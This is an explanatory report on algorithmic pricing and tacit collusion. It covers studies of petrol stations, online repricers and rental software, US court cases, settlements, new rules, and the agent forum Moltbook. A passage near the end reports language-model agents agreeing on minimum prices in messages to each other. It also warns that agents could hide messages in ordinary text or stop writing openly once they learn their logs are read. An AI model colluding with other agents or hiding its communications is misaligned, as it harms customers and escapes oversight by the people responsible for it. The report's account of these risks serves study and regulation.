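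The increase appeared only at stations that had a competitor nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. This is the study's best evidence that the software weakened competition, because a program that only predicted demand or costs better should also have helped a station with no competitors, or one whose rivals still set prices by hand. The pattern also matches Werner's two-seller laboratory markets, where the price rose when both sellers used an algorithm but did not change when only one did.

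In a draft with a slightly different method, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) estimated that when both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing software, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted it, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn how to keep prices high. Simple Q-learners would need more than a year to settle, but suppliers say that they first train their software on past records. Managers may also have needed a year to trust the software and stop overriding it, though suppliers say that most customers let it run by itself.

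Once all the stations in a market had adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Part of this result follows from the method, because the study treated faster reactions to rivals as a sign of adoption, but that doesn't explain the difference between cuts and rises.

The faster a rival responds, the less a seller gains by undercutting. In the earlier market with 60 buyers, suppose a round lasts a day. A seller that cuts its price from 4 to 3 earns an extra 60 a day until its rival matches the cut, and then 30 a day less than it did at the original price. If the rival takes a day to respond, the seller gains 60 and loses it over the next two days. If the rival takes an hour, the seller gains only 2.50 and loses it over the next two hours.

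The data don't show which program each station ran. Two stations might have bought the same program from one supplier, which could coordinate them, or different programs that learned separately to avoid price wars. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software, because the two cases call for different remedies. The method also assumes that brands changed nothing else when they introduced the software. If a head office told its stations to compete less aggressively at the same time, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of that instruction. Assad and colleagues state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any petrol brand or software company.

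### Online sellers that reset their prices

Sellers on online marketplaces often use simpler tools, called repricers, which calculate a seller's price from its rivals' prices by a fixed rule. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compares prices before and after sellers adopted repricers. Adopters lowered their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. A rule such as "charge a cent less than the cheapest rival" leads to a price war when several sellers use it.

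The companies that sell repricers responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to encourage rivals to follow, then start undercutting again. When a seller adopted such a strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. If both effects occurred in the same market, a price of 100 would fall to about 90 and then rise to about 101, so customers would lose everything they had gained. This is only an illustration, because the two estimates come from different sets of markets.

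In the similar cycles that Klein simulated, one seller always bore the cost of jumping back to a high price. A repricer can reduce that cost by resetting when few customers are buying, though rivals still have to follow. In Musolff's model, where each firm chooses a rule and leaves it to run, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. But cycles were still rare in the data, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller using a repricer.

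Resetting is a human-like habit that a programmer has written as a rule, so nobody needs to learn it or hide it. The Sling, a website on competition policy, notes that repricing companies on Amazon advertise that their products "avoid price wars" and look around the clock for chances to raise prices.

The before-and-after comparison is weakened because sellers choose when to adopt a repricer. A firm might buy one when it wants to clear its stock or when a new rival has appeared, and its price would then have fallen anyway. Some of the price drop in the first part of the study could therefore be due to whatever led the firm to adopt.

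Algorithms may also lower prices where shoppers find it hard to compare products. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), which combines a model of learning algorithms with data from Amazon, reports that heavier use of algorithms went with lower prices where search costs were high. One possible reason is that sellers who stop bidding against each other for advertising have lower costs and pass on some of the savings. In that case, the sellers would be colluding against the platform, and customers would benefit.

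### Apartment rents in the United States

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied its effects from 2005 to 2019. They identified property managers that used such software from old industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles, so they didn't have to infer adoption from prices. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used it, including those of the 20 largest managers.

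The software could affect rents in two ways. It could help each landlord respond faster to changes in demand, or it could recommend the rents that would earn the most for all its users together. Calder-Wang and Kim worked out how users would differ from other landlords in the same market in each case.

| | In a recession | In a recovery |
|---|---|---|
| If users respond faster | Lower rents, fewer empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats |
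| If users coordinate | Higher rents, more empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats |
| What happened | Lower rents, fewer empty flats (2008–2010) | Higher rents, more empty flats (2014–2016) |

The recession shows that users did respond faster. The recovery can't show whether they also coordinated, because both explanations predict the same thing.

A second comparison points to coordination. Until December 2017, two companies dominated this business, RealPage with a product called YieldStar and Rainmaker with one called LRO. In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Faster responses alone would have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction. The share of buildings that used the *other* product made no significant difference. But a rise in costs that hit all these buildings at once could produce the same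 pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim went on to a formal test in ten cities:

1. They estimated how renters choose between buildings, and so how many renters a building would lose by charging more, and to which other buildings.
2. They calculated the markup each landlord would charge to maximise its own profit, and the markup if all users of one product maximised their joint profit. The second is higher, because a renter who moves from one user's building to another's is no loss to the group.
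3. They subtracted each markup from the actual rent to get the costs that each theory implies.
4. They checked which set of costs looked more plausible, meaning unrelated to factors that should affect markups but not costs.

For both products, the test favoured joint profit over individual profit in the years before RealPage bought LRO. It found no significant sign of coordination between users of the two products, and the result for the merged company was not significant either. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised markups by an average of $25 a month per flat in 2019, across about 4.2 million flats. That comes to $1.26 billion a year, although they give the total as about $1.5 billion.

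Other estimates are higher. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, also tried to separate the effect of coordination from that of better forecasting. NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* puts the Council's estimate at $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, as described in a PYMNTS article, offer a reason the lower figure might be right. When most flats in a neighbourhood are full, a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants because rivals have little room for them. Competition would therefore have been holding rents down only a little, and landlords would have had little to gain by ending it.

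Calder-Wang and Kim say they did not see the algorithms and can't explain how coordination came about or judge whether it was legal. Their test compares two theories and picks the better one, which may still be wrong. Sharing information can also change rents without any collusion, because a landlord who learns that demand is strong everywhere will charge more on its own. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), sets out a method for telling the two apart.

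### How the law separates parallel prices from agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies only where there is an agreement. Two petrol stations that match prices by watching each other's signs do not violate it, even if they charge as much as a cartel would. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities in most countries look for communication between competitors because high prices can have many causes and nobody can observe the rule a manager uses to set them. A firm that independently installs a pricing algorithm that learns to keep prices high would not violate the law in most jurisdictions.

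Plaintiffs who sue over pricing software often allege a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy. The software company is the hub, and each client's contract with it is a spoke. The rim, an agreement among the clients, is hard to prove. Plaintiffs seldom have a document that proves it, so they point to the clients' similar behaviour together with "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions.

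Two US appeals courts have applied these ideas to hotels that used software from the same supplier, Cendyn. *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, compares the rulings.

| | Las Vegas hotels | Atlantic City casino-hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Case | *Gibson v. Cendyn* | *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* |
| Ruling | Ninth Circuit, August 2025 | Third Circuit, 29 July 2026 |
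| Alleged agreement | Each hotel's licence with Cendyn | A common plan among the hotels |
| Rivals' private data | No claim that the software shared it | Claim that the software used it in its recommendations |
| Use of recommendations | No claim that hotels had to accept them | Hotels allegedly accepted about 90% |
| Result | Case dismissed | Case may proceed |

In the Las Vegas case, the plaintiffs had dropped the hub-and-spoke theory and argued that the licences together restrained competition. The Ninth Circuit answered that the hotels could still price rooms "in accordance with their own judgment" (quoted in Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026.

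A lower court had dismissed the Atlantic City case too, partly because the hotels adopted the software at different times over 14 years and kept the right to set their own prices. The Third Circuit gave more weight to how the hotels allegedly used the software. They could override a recommendation only in "need and extreme circumstances", and the supplier scored each hotel on how often it did so. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos* (2026) reports that the court also relied on claims that room rates rose while occupancy fell. This is weak economic evidence because rising costs would have the same effect, which is why Calder-Wang and Kim did not treat a similar pattern in rents as conclusive.

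The ruling decides only that the claims are plausible enough to investigate. The Third Circuit refused the hotels' request to reconsider it, as Santoni (2026) reported on 5 October in *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit*.

Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Arnold & Porter thinks the courts applied the same law to different claims, while Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a possible conflict that the Supreme Court might have to resolve. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a case can go ahead if competitors gave the software company private data and the company pooled it to recommend prices, but not otherwise.

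That line is fairly easy for a court to apply, but it doesn't match the economic evidence well. German petrol stations can see every rival's price on a public system, and the repricers on Amazon, as The Sling observes, don't obviously share sensitive data. Prices rose in both markets, but neither would meet the test. The test would probably also exclude two shops that use the same language model as separate customers, even if their agents priced alike, because neither agent would see the other shop's private data.

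### RealPage

The largest of these disputes has ended in settlements, so no court has ruled on whether RealPage and the landlords broke the law. The US government sued RealPage in August 2024, and the Justice Department (2025) announced a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. A judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that the settlement includes no admission of wrongdoing and that North Carolina's separate case was then still active.

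The settlement limits the data more than the algorithm. According to the Justice Department, RealPage may train its models on private lease data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease. It may not use one landlord's private data to advise a competitor, or phone landlords to collect such data. It must also ensure that certain software features don't align competing landlords' prices. Year-old data still show how renters respond to prices. They are much less useful for finding out what a rival is charging this week, which a cartel needs to know to catch a member who undercuts the others, though a landlord could still watch advertised rents.

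Renters had also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. The settlements total $359,925,000. The defendants deny all wrongdoing, according to the renters' law firms, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026). Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court approved the settlements in October 2026. The sum covers leases over seven years but equals only about three months of the extra markup that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for 2019.

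States have brought their own claims against landlords. LivCor, owned by the investment company Blackstone, agreed in June 2026 to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Monterose (2026) reported in *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* that two more landlords settled with the District of Columbia for $9.3 million in September.

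### New rules

McQuade (2025) argued in the *Iowa Law Review* that existing antitrust law does not deal adequately with arrangements like RealPage's and that legislators should act. California did so with Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law forbids using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. Plaintiffs also no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions, which makes it easier to start a case.

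The definition is not limited to private data, so it could cover a repricer that reads public prices. But a plaintiff has to show a conspiracy or coercion, so the law would not cover two algorithms that independently learned to keep prices high. The same is true elsewhere.

In the European Union, the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee: the algorithm remains under the firm's control, and the firm can't escape liability by blaming it. Otherwise, the owner of a language-model agent might claim not to have known what the agent agreed to. Liability still requires an agreement or some other form of coordination between the firms.

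Advisers in Germany and the UK have considered going further. Clark and Ershov describe a 2018 report by Germany's Monopolies Commission, which suggested two legal changes if algorithms turned out to promote collusion. Firms that had broken competition law would have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed, and authorities might also hold liable the companies that supply the technical expertise. A British expert panel wrote in 2019 that, with more evidence of algorithms coordinating by themselves, "a change in the legal approach may become necessary". The German petrol study provides roughly that kind of evidence, but both bodies were considering pricing algorithms, not agents that can write to each other.

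### What agents leave in writing

Courts may find it easier to decide whether there was an agreement when agents negotiate in ordinary language. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game agreed on minimum prices in written messages. If the sellers had been people, a prosecutor would hardly need plus factors. A Q-learner that reached the same prices would leave only a price history and a table of numbers.

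This only helps if somebody keeps the messages and an investigator can get them. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text. An agent that learns its owner's lawyers read the log might stop making offers openly, just as human cartel members avoid email.

The GPT-4 agents wrote about avoiding price wars in private notes but never to each other, so the notes could suggest a motive without showing an agreement. Such notes could also mislead a court, since most of the models that wrote about price wars in Tran and Yu's experiment never started one.

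Clark and Ershov also mention finding and banning rules in the code that make collusion more likely. This suits a repricer, because a programmer wrote its pricing rule. A language model has no such rule in its code, so an authority would have to test its behaviour instead. Clark and Ershov suggest testing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them. A test of a language model would need to use the firm's actual instructions, because small changes in wording had large effects on GPT-4's prices.

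### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit that opened in January 2026, is the largest public place where language-model agents have met. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) explains that agents register through a software key, post and comment in topic groups, and vote on each other's posts, while people are "welcome to observe". Many of the agents have other jobs, such as managing someone's calendar or writing code. The homepage claimed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. That is about one post for every two agents, so many must never have posted.

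An owner can tell an agent what to post, or post through its account, so a striking conversation between agents may have been staged by people who wanted attention. Some researchers nevertheless accepted the site's description. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), for example, treats the site as a society without human users.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to distinguish agents' own activity from human intervention, partly by timing. An agent that runs on a schedule posts at regular intervals, and human intervention makes the gaps less regular. The paper measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Suppose one account leaves gaps of 3.8, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.1 hours, and another leaves gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 15 hours. Both average 4 hours, but the coefficient is 0.03 for the first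 and about 1.6 for the second. The paper treats values above 1 as a sign of human intervention.

Timing is a useful clue but not proof. An agent that posts whenever its owner gives it a new task will also post at irregular times, and a person can schedule posts to appear every four hours. Timing also doesn't reveal the influence of an owner who wrote the agent's personality in advance and then left it alone. *The Moltbook Illusion* therefore combines timing with other signals.

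*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more cautious. The most active account in its data made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. No person types that much, but a simple script could post that often, so even this rate doesn't prove that a language-model agent was choosing what to write. The paper did not check which accounts were human, and it calls the lack of a comparable human forum its most important gap.

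That gap affects most claims about how human-like Moltbook is. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites studies that found a few members do most of the posting, as in human communities. It also cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes, a more unequal distribution than is usual in human social systems. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) concludes that the agents either produce a thin imitation of human conversation, without sustained exchanges, or have social behaviour that looks very different from ours. If the first is true, the agents have copied the form of a forum from their training text, but not the back-and-forth that makes coordination possible.

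Moltbook's agents mostly talk. Measurements of agents trading with each other in real use are much harder to find, and the best-documented deals still come from trials such as Project Deal, where colleagues traded with Anthropic's money.
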